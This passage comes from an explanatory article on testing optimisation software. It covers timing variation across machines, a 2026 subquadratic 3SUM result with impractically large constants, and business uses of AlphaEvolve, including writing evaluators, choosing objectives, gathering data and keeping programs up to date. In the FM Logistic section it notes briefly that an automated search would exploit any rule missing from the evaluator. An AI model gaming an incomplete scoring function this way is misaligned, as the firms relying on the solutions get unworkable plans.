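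The same difficulties affect tests on NP-hard problems whenever running time matters. A heuristic with a ten-second limit completes more search steps on a faster processor, and a score that requires a program to be no slower than Gurobi can change from one machine to the next. The glassworks should therefore run the old and new programs several times each on its own computers, using the same orders, and compare the results order by order. If the new program's advantage is smaller than the variation between two runs of the old one, the glassworks will need many more orders to tell the programs apart.

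### Worst-case theory and practice

A theorem about running time has none of these problems, since it holds for every input and doesn't depend on which machine runs the test. It can still be useless to a firm, as with the October 2026 result on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. Claude found an algorithm with a smaller exponent, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened to $O(n^{1.9992})$ in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The central idea is to translate the problem into a matrix product in which only some entries matter, and to skip most of the work for the rest.

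The improvement is a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, which for a billion numbers is about 1.017, a saving of under 2 per cent. At a billion steps per second, the textbook method would take about 32 years, and the new one would finish some six months earlier if the constant factors were the same. But the $O(\cdot)$ notation hides a constant factor that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", and they describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form. Even without the constant, the new method would halve the work only for a list of about $2^{1250}$ numbers or more, a figure with 377 digits.

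3SUM is also not NP-hard, unless P = NP, because the textbook method already solves it in polynomial time. The result does apply to one NP-hard problem, knapsack. For a knapsack of capacity $t$, the new technique is the first to lower the exponent of $t$ below 2, though only slightly. This does not contradict P ≠ NP, because the running time still grows with the capacity itself, as it does in the table method for subset sum. The same huge constants apply here too.

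Theorists value the 3SUM algorithm because it overturns a hypothesis on which many other results rested, but a planner choosing software can ignore it. AlphaEvolve's formula for Borg has no proven guarantee, but it saves 0.7 per cent of Google's computers. On a fleet with different jobs, it might do worse than the function it replaced.

### Objectives, data, constraints and upkeep

Every test described so far begins after somebody has decided what counts as a good solution. In practice that decision takes much of the effort. AlphaEvolve users must supply a starting program and an evaluator, the script that scores each candidate. Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* reports that writing the evaluator was the decisive step at FM Logistic, because the shortest routes were not always workable in a live warehouse. The evaluator minimised the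 distance per item picked and penalised programs that overloaded a truck, assigned a box twice, left older orders waiting or took too long to compute. A search would have exploited the absence of any rule the team forgot, and a model that writes a solver from a description can also drop a rule, as in the translation errors described earlier.

The objective often depends on a judgement about money that no algorithm can make. The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand over 28 days and added a heavy penalty for forecasts that were too low. A shop with expensive storage and customers willing to wait might instead have penalised forecasts that were too high.

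Data can be harder to get than the algorithm. The chemical company BASF had tried and failed several times to model its supply network with fixed rules. Its planners were making decisions that nobody had written down. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve searched for rules that reproduce the observed production amounts and stock levels, and found, for example, that planners group production runs together to save time at the plant. Without such a model, a company cannot test a better plan. Software benchmarks leave out a similar stage. Chen and colleagues point out that the tests often specify which code or workload the agent should improve, whereas an engineer first has to find out which operation is worth improving.

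Someone also has to take responsibility for the change. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools and also uses AlphaEvolve, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." For a routing program, the people who agree to the constraints may include drivers, a works council and the customers who asked for morning deliveries. They may change their minds once they see the first routes.

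After release, the program becomes outdated as the warehouse changes. FM Logistic is looking into using AI to decide where in the warehouse to store each product. If the company moves the best-selling goods, the old set of 60 tours will no longer represent the warehouse. Someone will have to collect new tours, check that the penalties still match the warehouse's current rules, and compare the old and new programs again.
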